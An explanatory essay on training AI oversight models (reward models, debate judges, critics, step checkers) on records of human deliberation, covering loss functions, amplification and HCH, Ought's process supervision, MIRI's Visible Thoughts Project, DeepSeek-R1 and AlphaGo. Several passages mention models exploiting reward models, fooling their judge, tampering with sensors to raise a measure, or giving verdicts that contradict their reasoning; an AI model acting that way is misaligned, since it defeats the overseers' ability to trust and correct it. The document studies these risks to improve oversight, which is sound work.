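# Using records of human deliberation as training data for oversight models

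## What the records are and how an oversight model learns from them

Oversight models are AI models that judge, score or criticise the output of other AI systems. Developers build them because nobody can read everything a modern language model writes, and because a reader often cannot tell a true answer from one that only sounds true. They usually make an oversight model by training a general language model further on human judgements. Many datasets of these judgements contain only verdicts, such as which of two answers a person preferred. Others also keep some trace of the person's reasoning, such as a recording of speech, marks beside the steps of a solution, an exchange of arguments or a few sentences of justification. A record of deliberation is a stored trace of people reasoning towards a judgement, alone or with others. The hope is that training on such records will teach a model to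 judge, and not just to imitate past verdicts as a model trained on verdicts alone might.

The most common oversight model is the reward model. It scores answers, and the scores serve as rewards in reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which another model tries outputs and shifts towards those that get higher rewards. A classic reward model outputs only a number. A generative reward model writes out its reasons before giving a verdict, and Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, put the compute needed for one such judgement at more than a hundred times that for a bare score. A judge of debates reads two opposed cases and decides which answer is right. A critic writes down what is wrong with a piece of work, so that a person or another model can act on it. A checker of solution steps goes through a worked solution, or the log of an AI agent's actions, and marks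 where it went wrong. These types overlap, since a generative reward model is more or less a critic that also gives a verdict.

### The kinds of record

Think-aloud recordings come closest to the thinking itself, because people voice their thoughts while they work. Psychologists have used the method for decades, and automatic transcription now lets them use it with hundreds of people in a single study. Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, recorded 640 people playing the Game of 24, an arithmetic puzzle. Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026), in *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, had 64 people work out 25 video games that came without instructions, and matched their speech to 136,876 game actions. An on-screen reminder prompted players who fell silent, but they still did not voice every change in their thinking, and sometimes an interjection was the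 only sign of an insight.

Recordings like these also contain many failures. *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (2025) collected 1,346 think-aloud transcripts on 30 problems that need no expertise, and only 507 of them ended in a correct answer. A model trained to reproduce the whole set would learn mostly from reasoning that went wrong. Liu and colleagues released only successful runs, but those runs still include wrong turns and recoveries.

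Someone writing a solution for readers, such as a worked answer in a textbook, already knows the answer, leaves out the dead ends and puts the steps in whatever order is easiest to follow. The text therefore rarely shows anyone suspecting a mistake and going back to check, which is most of an overseer's job.

A step label records a person's judgement of whether one step of a written solution is correct. It contains almost no text, but it shows which step the judgement applies to.

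Debate transcripts contain arguments meant to win. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), two people debated a question about a science-fiction story that the judge had not read, one defending the right answer and the other a wrong one. Each turn allowed 750 characters, including up to 250 of verified quotation from the story. The judge wrote comments and questions, gave a probability for each answer every round, and chose when to stop. A debater's score was the logarithm (to base 2) of the probability that the judge finally gave to that debater's answer, so a debater defending the wrong answer scored higher by misleading the judge. The judge's score was the logarithm of the final probability given to the right answer, minus 0.05 for every extra round. A judge who finished at 90 per cent after two extra rounds would get about −0.25. Under a rule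 of this form, judges do best on average by reporting what they really believe. In each transcript, one debater argues for a falsehood, while the judge's comments and changing probabilities record an honest attempt to find the right answer, so it matters a lot which speaker the model learns from.

Rationales, finally, are the reasons that annotators write beside their verdicts, usually after reaching them. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), annotators rated two answers on qualities such as correctness and verbosity, placed their preference on a scale from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), and justified the choice. Its successor, HelpSteer3, covers 40,476 comparisons, and its annotators were asked for justifications of 10 to 50 words. Three to five people judge each comparison. The researchers keep the three verdicts that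 agree best and discard the comparison if those three lie more than two points apart. In HelpSteer2 this filtering raised agreement between annotators from 0.489 to 0.843, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The final verdict is therefore an average that may not match any single annotator's verdict, whereas each rationale comes from one person. The procedure also doesn't guarantee that the reason an annotator wrote down is why they reached their verdict.

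### Three ways to train on a record

An invented item makes the training methods easier to compare. A user asks what an £80 coat costs after a discount of 25 per cent and then a further 10 per cent off the reduced price. Answer A replies in one line that the coat costs £54. Answer B has a heading, bullet points and a friendly explanation, and arrives at £52. The annotator prefers A and writes a rationale of 60 words:

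> Answer B adds the two discounts and takes 35 per cent off the full price, but the second discount applies to the already reduced price. The right figure is £54, which Answer A gives. Answer B has a much clearer layout and explains each line, so a reader might trust it, but its total misleads the shopper.

**Imitation.** The simplest method trains the model to predict the text of the record word by word. If $x$ stands for the question and the two answers, and $w_1, \dots, w_n$ for the words of the record, the loss (the quantity that training tries to reduce) is

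$$L = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(w_i \mid x, w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})$$

Take a record of only three words, "A is better", and a model that gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. With natural logarithms the loss is 0.69 + 0.22 + 0.11, or about 1.02. It would reach zero only if the model were certain of every word. (Real models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, but counting words keeps the sums simple.)

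Training text usually puts the reasons first and the verdict last. In the coat item, the rationale is 60 words long and the verdict is one word. If the model initially gives each word of the rationale a probability of 0.40 and the correct verdict a probability of 0.50, the rationale adds about 55 to the loss and the verdict adds 0.69, a little over 1 per cent of the total. Becoming certain of the correct verdict would reduce the loss by 0.69. Raising the probability of each rationale word from 0.40 to 0.41 would reduce it by 1.48, more than twice as much, and a model can do this just by learning the phrases that annotators like.

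Some of those 60 words do matter to the judgement, especially "£54", but plain imitation gives them no more weight than "much clearer layout". The verdict word poses another problem, because the text before it already includes the fact that B's total is wrong. The model therefore practises drawing a conclusion from a person's reasons, but in use it will have only its own. *CompassJudger-2* (2025) makes the related point that ordinary imitation trains the verdict only after fixed lead-ins, and it adds a separate loss on the verdict that covers many different lead-ins.

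A developer can change the balance by averaging the loss within each part of the record and then adding the averages:

$$L = \lambda_r \cdot \frac{1}{n_r}\sum_{\text{rationale}} -\log p(w_i) \;+\; \lambda_v \cdot \frac{1}{n_v}\sum_{\text{verdict}} -\log p(w_i)$$

Here $n_r$ and $n_v$ are the numbers of words in the rationale and the verdict, and each $p(w_i)$ depends on the preceding text as before. The developer sets the weights $\lambda_r$ and $\lambda_v$. With both weights at 1, the coat rationale contributes 0.92 and the verdict 0.69, which raises the verdict's share of the total from about 1 per cent to 43 per cent.

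This seems to matter in practice. Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*, used a loss of this type for guardrails, which are models that decide whether a user's request is safe. Their results on simple reasoning text cover 18 combinations of training set, test set and task. With the ordinary loss, adding reasoning to the training text worsened the score in all 18. The weighted loss did better than the ordinary one in 17, and better than training without reasoning in 14. Their loss has other components, so the weighting may not account for all of the improvement.

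*Neuro-Symbolic Financial Reasoning via Deterministic Fact Ledgers and Adversarial Low-Latency Hallucination Detector* (Agand, 2026), from a small company lab, describes a more extreme case. A one-word verdict accompanies about 150 words of analysis, so the verdict makes up less than 0.7 per cent of the terms in the loss. The test paired each sound financial answer with a sabotaged copy, and the model had to judge both correctly to score. With the ordinary loss, it got 11.5 per cent of pairs right, worse than random guessing, because it had learned to approve nearly everything. Multiplying the verdict's weight by 50 raised the score to 29.5 per cent but made training unstable. Capping the penalty for any one word stabilised training but lowered the score to 22.9 per cent, and a smaller weight on a rare third verdict then raised it to 32.5 per cent. *Balanced Thinking* (2026) describes the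 same imbalance in models that reason about images, and likewise separates the answer from the reasoning.

Islam and colleagues had the model itself write the reasoning, and Agand's data came from a largely automated pipeline. HelpSteer2 has the nearest comparison using human rationales. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues trained a model to imitate full justifications, and it scored 88.1 on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models. When they trained it on the same data to output only which response was better, it scored 90.0. The gap could be because the rest of the justification diluted the verdict, or because the rationales weren't very good.

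**Predicting the verdict.** A model can also learn from the judgement and ignore the prose. For preferences the usual tool is the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns the scores $r_A$ and $r_B$ of two answers into a probability that a person prefers A:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives the human verdict. Suppose the human preferred the one-line Answer A, but the untrained model gives it a score of 0.2 and the well-presented Answer B a score of 1.2. The formula then gives the human verdict a probability of 0.27, and the loss is 1.31. Training raises A's score and lowers B's. Once A leads by one point, the probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues introduced a variant that multiplies the loss by the strength of the preference, so that "much better" counts three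 times as much as "slightly better".

All of this loss comes from the verdict, which corrects a flaw in plain imitation. But the formula doesn't refer to discounts, so a model can reduce the loss either by doing the sum or by merely coming to favour one-line answers.

Step labels narrow that gap. For each step the model outputs a probability $q$ that the step is right, and the loss is $-\log q$ if the person marked it right and $-\log(1-q)$ if the person marked it wrong. Answer B first adds 25 and 10 to get 35, then takes 35 per cent off £80 to get £52. Marking the addition wrong shows the model which step contains the error, and favouring short answers no longer helps. Annotators need a rule for labelling the subtraction, because its arithmetic is correct but it relies on the incorrect 35 per cent.

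**Rewarding matched reasons.** Reinforcement learning can bring the rationale back without making the model reproduce its wording. In the method of Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, a language model first breaks each human rationale into separate reasons. The coat rationale might yield three: B wrongly adds the discounts, A's figure of £54 is right, and B's tidy layout could win trust it hasn't earned. The model in training writes its own list of reasons, most important first, followed by a verdict. Another language model then matches the two lists, pairing each reason with at most one other. The reward is a product:

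$$R = R_{\text{rationale}} \times R_{\text{outcome}}, \qquad R_{\text{rationale}} = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{k} P_k \, m_k$$

$R_{\text{outcome}}$ is 1 if the model's verdict agrees with the human verdict and 0 if not. $|H|$ is the number of human reasons, $m_k$ is 1 if the model's $k$-th reason has a match and 0 otherwise, and $P_k$ is the share of the model's first $k$ reasons that have a match.

Suppose the model writes that A is more concise, then that B adds percentages which apply one after the other, then that £54 is correct, and picks A. Its second and third reasons match human reasons, so the reward is (1/2 + 2/3) ÷ 3, or 0.39. If the remark about concision came last, the reward would be 0.67. The reward is zero if the model picks B, whatever its reasons. It is also zero if the model picks A for concision alone, although a reward based only on the verdict would give that attempt full marks.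 The model makes several attempts at each item, and training moves it towards those that score above the group's average. The model's rationale consistency is the share of human reasons that it also gives, here two out of three.

The multiplication is there because, when Wang, Liu and colleagues rewarded matching reasons alone, the model began to give verdicts that contradicted its own reasoning. A machine also judges whether the reasons match, and it makes errors. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), which scores similarity to human critiques, reports that this signal is 85.71 per cent accurate and attributes unstable training to its noise. Human critiques are also costly to collect, so *EnGRICH* (2026) extracts general criteria from them to score a model's reasons on items where people left only a verdict.

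### A test for transfer of judgement

Any of these methods can produce a model that agrees with its annotators on material like its training data. Researchers can check whether the model has learned good judgement from the annotators by testing it on kinds of item absent from its training, including items where surface cues point to the wrong verdict.

Tests need misleading cues as well as unseen items. Xu and Gao (2026) found in *Auditing Failure Attribution* that a model can score almost perfectly on unseen tasks while doing very little checking. They trained small models to find the faulty step in logs of an agent playing a text game. On tasks absent from training, the models picked the right step in 99.7 to 100 per cent of runs. But in nearly every log, the agent's written reasoning happened to stop at the faulty step. When Xu and Gao filled the later steps with plausible reasoning and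 left the error where it was, accuracy fell by 31 to 99 points. Models without this training lost at most 9 points after the same change. Software had planted the errors in these logs, so the figures don't show how often human records contain a similar giveaway.

For preference verdicts, the benchmark RM-Bench builds the conflict in by giving each right and each wrong answer in three styles: short, long, and long with formatting. Its Hard split, as *Patterning in Practice* (2026) defines it, takes the pairings in which the wrong answer has the more elaborate style, and the coat item would belong there. A reward model that Wang, Zeng and colleagues trained on the English part of HelpSteer3 chose a short right answer over a short wrong one 84.6 per cent of the time, and over a long wrong one 59.8 per cent of the time. A model trained only on the coding comparisons scored 94.0 on the Easy split,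 where style favours the right answer, and 52.2 on the Hard split, which is close to guessing. The guidelines for those comparisons told annotators to value comments and coding style as well as correctness, so this model may have learned exactly what the annotators were looking for. A test has to fix its standard of correctness beforehand, because whether a cue misleads depends on that standard.

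A fair test based on the coat example would include a reversed version, in which the long, tidy answer gives £54 and the one-line answer gives £52, and the model would get credit only for judging both versions correctly. The test would also include material unrelated to discounts, such as a contract clause or a piece of code. It would compare the trained model with the same model before training, to show what the records added, and with a copy trained on the verdicts without the rationales, to show whether the recorded deliberation added anything.

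## The case for teaching models how people deliberate

A bare verdict on the coat question would not show a model whether the annotator had done the sum or just liked short answers. Some researchers hope to remove that ambiguity by training on the deliberation itself. Their case has four premises. People can judge hard matters if they reason in small enough steps. A model trained on the steps learns the method as well as the answers. Other people can check a method once it is written down. A model that copies a process people endorse has less room to pursue a bad goal by means that nobody foresaw.

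Much of this case comes from Paul Christiano, who developed it partly at OpenAI, and from Ought, a research organisation that set out to apply machine learning to deliberation. Ought wrote in *Factored Cognition* that a model needs examples of thinking to learn from, and that the only concrete way Ought knew to get them was to "record how people deliberate using explicit actions in narrow contexts". A model could imitate these small actions, and developers could then apply it repeatedly to larger questions. In an early proposal of this kind, *Automating dialogs by learning cognitive actions on a shared workspace*, a model would predict a person's next action on a page of working notes, and people would step in wherever the model wasn't yet good enough.

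### A person who consults copies of themselves

Ought uses a thought experiment to explain the belief that small steps can solve hard problems. You have 15 minutes and a computer to answer a question from a field of physics you have never heard of, which isn't enough time. Now suppose you can hand out up to 100 tasks to copies of yourself, who are as able as you are but answer instantly. If each copy can also call on 100 copies, you have 10,100 assistants, and a third level brings the total to more than a million. None of them thinks for longer than 15 minutes or needs to understand the whole problem.

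Christiano had already taken this idea to its limit in 2016. He imagined a man called Hugh with a machine that answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on indefinitely. Christiano called this HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH", and thought it was the best precise definition he had of a person's enlightened judgement, although he saw many problems with it. If HCH were the target for an oversight model, the model would aim for what annotators would conclude after looking into everything they thought relevant, instead of what they concluded in a few minutes. Christiano was unsure how well any version that could be built would work. If Hugh is cautious, the system is more likely to serve his interests but is also less capable.

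Nobody can build HCH itself, but a model might approach it by repeated imitation. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) uses Amp(M) for a person who answers questions with help from a model M, and defines imitative amplification as training M over and over to imitate Amp(M):

$$M_{t+1} \approx \mathrm{Amp}(M_t)$$

The starting model $M_0$ is useless, so Amp($M_0$) is effectively a person working alone, and $M_1$ learns to imitate that person. $M_2$ then imitates a person whose helpers are each as good as a person working alone, and $M_3$ imitates a person whose helpers have helpers. If every imitation were perfect, each round would add a level to the tree.

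Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, turned this into a working system. A person receives a question $Q$, puts subquestions to the current model, reads its answers and gives a final answer $A$. The system stores the whole exchange:

$$\tau = (Q, Q_1, A_1, \dots, Q_k, A_k, A)$$

In the coat example, $Q$ is which answer is right, $Q_1$ is what the coat costs after the first discount (£60), $Q_2$ is what it costs after a further 10 per cent off (£54), and $A$ is that Answer A is right. A second model trains on such transcripts, which are records of deliberation, and learns to choose subquestions and combine the replies in the person's place. The two models then answer many new questions together, and the main model trains on the resulting question-answer pairs.

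In the 2018 experiments, a hand-written algorithm took the place of a person on five kinds of puzzle. In one puzzle, the task was to find where an item ends up after dozens of rounds of the same shuffle, and the algorithm would split ten rounds into two sets of five. The main model learned all five puzzles almost as quickly as a model trained on correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the algorithm per puzzle, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. So a model can learn to answer hard questions by building on easier ones, without anyone supplying the hard answers, at least where the questions can be split cleanly.

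Christiano and colleagues said their experiments did not show whether people can split up interesting real questions, but they thought it likely. Ten copies of the model working together only have to do slightly better than one for the model to have something to learn from, and organisations of people often do much better than individuals.

### Ought's argument for supervising the process

Ought (2022) extended the argument to AI systems in general. Developers can supervise a system's outcomes, adjusting it according to how well its results turn out, or its process, checking whether each step of the work makes sense given the reasons for it. Archaeologists rely on process when they date the first stone tools. Nobody can check the date directly, but anyone with the training can check the reasoning, which uses minerals in the sediment to infer the state of the Earth's magnetic field when the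 layer formed, and then uses the state of the field to infer the layer's age.

Ought was mainly interested in reviews of scientific literature. Someone wondering whether to take iron supplements might define the question precisely, search for papers, and check whether each one studied people similar to themselves, reports a randomised trial and has a tolerable risk of bias. They would then drop the papers that fail and summarise the rest. For each step, a developer can collect human demonstrations and train a model on them.

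Ought expected two benefits. One was that training on deliberation could help AI with tasks whose results arrive slowly. The results of a vaccine policy or a plan for governing AI may take decades to appear, so developers can hardly train on them, whereas data on what keeps people watching videos arrives within minutes. Ought worried that AI would become very good at the quick tasks and stay bad at the slow, important ones.

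The other benefit was safety. Any measure of outcomes is a stand-in for what people want, and a sufficiently capable system will raise the measure by whatever means is easiest, which could include tampering with sensors or corrupting an institution. Ought compared two advisers for business decisions. One is trained on financial returns and learns to favour whatever made money, even if nobody understands why it did. The other is trained on process and imitates decisions that a well-informed supervisor approves beforehand, so it does not learn to favour a profitable scheme that no supervisor would approve.

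This is probably the best argument for imitating people, but it applies less widely than it seems to. Under reinforcement learning, a model is rewarded for whatever its judge scores highly, and fooling the judge is one way to score highly, even if the judge learned from excellent human deliberation. Christiano and colleagues suspected that many important applications would use reinforcement learning, with developers learning a reward function from the person and the model together and then training the model to maximise it. The protection also depends on the quality of the endorsed process, because a model that copies the process faithfully also copies its faults.

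Ought acknowledged that the competing approach, adjusting a whole system towards a single measure, nearly always improves the score on that measure, and that such systems had already beaten more structured ones in computer vision and language processing. Ought's own later work also used outcomes. In *Iterated Decomposition* (2023), which deals with questions about science, a developer designed most of the steps rather than drawing them from records of people thinking, then compared the final answers with gold-standard ones to find which step needed fixing.

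### What people managed in small steps

Ought (2020) tested with people whether small, isolated steps are enough for sound judgement. An expert read a film review and wrote a claim about it that they considered at least 90 per cent likely to be true or at least 90 per cent likely to be false. Whether or not the claim was true, the expert then made a case for it from subclaims and supporting quotations, and a second expert added quotations to undermine it. Each participant saw one step of the case without the others and estimated how likely it was to hold. At least four people judged each step, and the claim passed only if every step passed.

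The analysis covers 49 claims and 2,722 judgements. Participants who saw only the claim were guessing, with a median estimate of 50 per cent. Accuracy was 55 per cent with the claim alone, 65 per cent with quotations added, and 69 per cent with both subclaims and quotations. Ought chose the cut-offs for each condition after seeing the data, which inflates all three figures. Calling every claim false would have scored 51 per cent. Under other cut-offs, the 69 per cent fell to 59 or 55. At the cut-off that gave 69 per cent, the judges accepted only one of the 25 false claims, but they also rejected 14 of the 24 true ones.

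The judges' most common mistake was overlooking missing evidence. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. Its subclaims were that the reviewer discussed the film's politics and was excited that the film was spreading. Judges accepted this, but the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic view of history. The second expert could see the gap but could not point it out, because the rules allowed only quotations, and a quotation cannot show that something is absent.

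Goldhaber and Evans's *Solving math problems by relay* describes an earlier, looser experiment. In late 2018, 103 volunteer programmers worked on 40 mathematical programming problems for ten minutes at a time, each passing notes and code to the next person. Together they solved four of the 40. The problems received 72 minutes of work on average, though some got far more than others, and one programmer working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem. Goldhaber and Evans warn that the participants were new to this way of working and that nobody ran a proper comparison. One participant recalled making the most progress when the notes contained a self-contained next step, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. In a few rounds, reading the problem and the notes took all ten minutes.

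Neither experiment is strong evidence against HCH, which involves far more people than anyone could recruit. But that scale also makes the belief in small steps hard to test. Support for it still comes mostly from thought experiments and the analogy with organisations.

### The Visible Thoughts Project

In November 2021 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, tried to buy records of thinking on a large scale. It hypothesized that training language models to produce visible thoughts would make the models easier to understand, and perhaps more capable. To test this, it wanted stories written as a text role-playing game, in which a "dungeon master" describes a scene, a player types what their character does, and the dungeon master continues the story. The writers would also record the dungeon master's thoughts.

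Each step of a story begins with these thoughts, which average about 250 words. The player then sees a prompt of about 50 words and responds with an action of 2 to 20 words. Short notes can follow the prompt or the action, and the step ends with the action retold as part of the story. In MIRI's sample, the hero hears a shout at a magical academy. According to the thoughts, it came from Morven, a fire mage who has just found a zombie, and the hero's roommate recognises the voice but doesn't know about the zombie. In the prompt, the roommate worries that Morven will set the academy on fire.

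In its guide for writers, MIRI asks for "Watsonian" thoughts about events inside the story and "Doylist" thoughts about how to tell it, such as that the characters need a new clue. Writers also mark facts that the story mustn't contradict later. Unlike most annotators' rationales, these thoughts come before the text and are supposed to help produce it. Each sample's two writers took turns so that neither wrote both a thought and the prompt that followed it, and they noticed immediately when a thought left out something the prompt needed.

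MIRI offered $20,000 for each of the first ten complete stories, or "runs", of about 1,000 steps and 300,000 words. It offered another $1 million to anyone who could deliver 100 more, which it guessed would take about 20 years of authors' time. It then planned to train a large model by imitation to predict the next thoughts from the story so far, and the next prompt from the story plus a thought. If this worked, an outsider could read the thoughts to foresee what happened next, or edit a thought to change the story. Nate Soares, who wrote the announcement, had little hope for safety plans that depend on human-like thoughts, but he wanted evidence about whether models could have them.

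In January 2022 MIRI accepted its first partial run, which was 266 steps long and earned $5,320 at $20 a step. From March 2023 it paid $10 a step for new runs, or roughly 3 cents a word. Applicants got $100 for a sample of six to eight steps and, if MIRI liked it, $50 for five more. Recruitment stopped in October 2023. MIRI's *May 2024 Newsletter* (2024) announced the closure, and the project's page marks it as shut down from 31 May 2024. (The writers' guide has 31 May 2023, evidently a misprint, since the same guide dates the end of recruitment to October 2023.)

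MIRI had hoped to get a useful dataset and to find someone who could build an organisation around it, but wrote in the newsletter that "Neither hope played out". It added that data worth having in 2022 might not be worth having two years later. By then developers were getting models to write out their reasoning by other means, such as prompting. MIRI thanked many writers in the newsletter but did not say how many runs they finished, and it does not seem to have reported training any model on them. The project therefore provides some evidence about how hard it is to buy such records, but almost none about what a model would learn from them.

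### Copies, errors and unspoken judgement

A model may reproduce the text of someone's deliberation without deliberating in the same way. Readers of MIRI's announcement objected that a model could predict the thoughts by one mechanism and the story by another, in which case the thoughts would not help explain how the model produced the story. MIRI's plan to edit the thoughts partly addresses this objection. If an editor changes the thoughts to make Morven a water mage and the roommate in the story still worries about fire, the model is not using the thoughts. If the roommate starts to worry about flooding, the model is using them, though it may also be using considerations it never writes down.

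Christiano and colleagues accept the objection and build on it. They train their main model only on questions and final answers, and expect its procedure to differ from the steps that produced those answers. They want the model to have this freedom because working through a problem in separate pieces can be much less efficient than taking it as a whole. But the main model then has no written method to check, and one trained this way on discounts could again learn to favour one-line answers. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* therefore adds another safeguard, in which the person inspects the model, with the model's help, whenever its training target changes. This works only if the person can recognise a bad method inside a neural network, and copying human deliberation doesn't teach anyone to do that.

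Small errors are a separate problem because they add up. If a conclusion needs $n$ steps and each is right with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chain is right with probability $p^n$. At 99 per cent per step, a chain of 100 steps succeeds 37 per cent of the time, and a chain of 10,100 steps practically never does. In the longest relay that Goldhaber and Evans ran, a bug in one line of code survived all 41 players because it was so hard to find in ten minutes. EleutherAI, a research group, saw errors increase with depth when it prompted a language model to work through nested arithmetic.

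The usual way to stop errors accumulating across steps is to add checks. Ought imagined a separate part of the system that would catch errors before they mattered, and step labels on mathematical solutions are one way to train such a checker. Voting could also help in theory. Taking the majority answer from three independent attempts at each step would cut a 1 per cent error rate to about 0.03 per cent, and a chain of 100 steps would then succeed 97 per cent of the time. But copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so the extra votes may add very little. In its film experiment, Ought had expected that combining the judgements of several people would smooth out occasional errors, but the judges disagreed so widely that the results depended heavily on how Ought combined them.

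Some good judgement may also be impossible to put into words, or at least into a few words. One of the Ebert reviews describes a woman called Ruth who suffers a series of small indignities. The paragraph as a whole makes clear that Ebert likes the film, but hardly any single sentence does. Another review mentions "kids" and "brats", which judges could easily take to mean teenagers. The evidence that these characters are adults was scattered across the review and hard to fit into a 200-character quotation. Ought proposed larger trees, and rebuttals in the expert's own words, but had not tried either.

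Christiano and colleagues argue, more convincingly, that the person never has to spell everything out. Someone comparing two designs for a transit system can ask for separate estimates of cost and usefulness, then weigh them by a sense of what matters that they couldn't fully explain. The model learns from the decision. This should work when the part they can't explain fits into one short step. It would not help with a judgement that depends on having read a whole long document, because nobody in these schemes does that.

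## The case for learning from outcomes instead, and the middle course

Judgement that people can't put into words is a problem only for training methods that require it in writing. Outcome supervision doesn't, because it rewards the model for a correct final answer or verdict, regardless of how the model reasoned.

Part of the case for learning from outcomes is that human records are expensive, as MIRI found, and come from people of limited ability who may not report accurately how they reached their answers. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), Guo, Yang and colleagues at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek argue that copying human solutions, which seldom show the checking, caps a model at the level of its examples and keeps it from finding better, less human ways to reason. Their alternative, where a computer can easily check the answer, is to let a model try many lines of reasoning and keep whatever works.

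### Training without worked examples

Guo and colleagues took a general language model that had only been through pretraining, in which a model learns to predict ordinary text, and gave it problems in subjects such as mathematics and coding. The model attempted each problem 16 times. A program compared the final answer with the known one, or ran the code against tests, and scored each attempt 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong. A second reward depended only on layout, and neither reward depended on the quality of the reasoning.

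Training then compared each attempt with the rest of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$. Ignoring layout, if four of the 16 attempts are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right attempt gets about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the text of the right attempts more likely, including whatever reasoning came before the answer.

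The resulting model, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, and finished well above the average human competitor. Taking the most common answer from several attempts raised the score to 86.7 per cent. The model's responses grew much longer during training, and it increasingly rechecked its work and tried other approaches, although nobody had shown it examples of doing so.

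Nobody had deliberately shown R1-Zero examples of reasoning, but it was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books, including a lot of mathematics and code. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that this exposed the model to a lot of written reasoning, so it could already produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from. R1-Zero is therefore good evidence that a developer can skip purpose-made records, but it isn't evidence that outcomes alone can teach a model to reason.

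R1-Zero's reasoning was also hard to read, and it sometimes switched between English and Chinese mid-thought. For the public model, R1, the company went back to the pretrained model and first had it imitate a few thousand examples of conversational, first-person reasoning. R1-Zero produced the reasoning, annotators rewrote some of it in a more natural style, a language model rewrote more in the same way, and people checked the results, so these examples weren't records of human deliberation either. Guo and colleagues say the motive was mainly to please users, and they warn that the style may create unwarranted trust. That warning probably matters to anyone who plans to rely on an oversight model's written reasons.

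Scores at successive stages show what the change cost and gained:

| Test | R1-Zero | Imitation only | Imitation, then reinforcement learning | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 (mathematics) | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.5 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 83.3 |

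The drop from 77.9 to 59.0 is weak evidence that human-like reasoning lowers performance, because the model in the second column had not yet had any reinforcement learning. Its score was still far above the 15.6 from which R1-Zero started. The final R1's lower scores on CNMO and GPQA are better evidence that human patterns limit a model's performance. These scores are also ambiguous, because R1's training included a reward for keeping to one language, which slightly reduced performance, and a lot of material unrelated to reasoning.

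### What happened in Go

The board game Go provides an older and cleaner comparison. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) trained a network on 30 million positions from human games until it could predict the human move 57.0 per cent of the time. They then trained a copy by having it play against earlier versions of itself, with a reward only for winning, and it beat the original network in more than 80 per cent of games. Their full program, AlphaGo, still took its candidate moves from the original network, because its look-ahead search worked better with them. Silver and colleagues presume this is because people consider a varied set of promising moves, whereas the self-play network had settled on a single best one.

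AlphaGo also contained a network closer to an oversight model, which estimated who would win from a given position. Trained on human games, it memorised the results, with an error of 0.19 on the training positions and 0.37 on new ones. Trained on 30 million positions, each from a different self-play game, it had errors of 0.226 and 0.234. The human games may have been fine individually, but successive positions in one game are nearly identical and share a result. A network like this therefore needs a huge number of separate games, which self-play can supply.

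A later program, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games and began with random moves. For comparison, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, trained a second network of the same design on human games. That network predicted 60.4 per cent of expert moves and remained the better predictor, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of training. After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100–0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. It rediscovered corner sequences that professionals use, but later preferred variations that were previously unknown.

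A larger version, after 40 days of training, beat a program called AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. Master used the same learning method but started from human games. It also kept some hand-built features, so the match is a poor test of whether starting from human games helps.

The oversight model that best predicts annotators' decisions may not be the best judge, so a developer who measures only agreement with annotators could pick the wrong one.

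### Where no rule settles the winner

That lesson depends on having some other way to tell who judged well. Go has rules for this, but AlphaGo Zero still needed an unusually exact scoring system in training, because the ordinary human ones are not well defined for games that stop before the borders are settled. No such system exists for legal advice or a plan for a new hospital. If a developer uses a person's verdict as the outcome instead, the training is again limited by that person's judgment.

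DeepSeek's choices show how much the method depends on reliable checking. Guo and colleagues left mathematical proofs out of the training problems because they are hard to grade. They also refused to use reward models for reasoning tasks because they had seen models in training learn to exploit them. They had no alternative to reward models for general requests, but they used them only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps. The best-known success of outcome supervision therefore came from keeping oversight models out of training as far as possible.

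Learning to get answers right also doesn't seem to make a model good at checking. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) report in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that models trained on final answers still often write invalid proofs, and often approve incorrect proofs with obvious flaws. Bad reasoning can still happen to produce a right answer.

A developer can try to create outcomes for a judge to learn from. In *J1* (2025), Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues paired correct and incorrect answers to 5,000 mathematics problems. For 17,000 ordinary user requests, they had a language model distort the request and answer the distorted version, and they counted that answer as the worse of the pair. The judge wrote out its reasoning before each verdict and earned a reward only if it chose the better answer in both orders. The training used no human preferences or human reasons.

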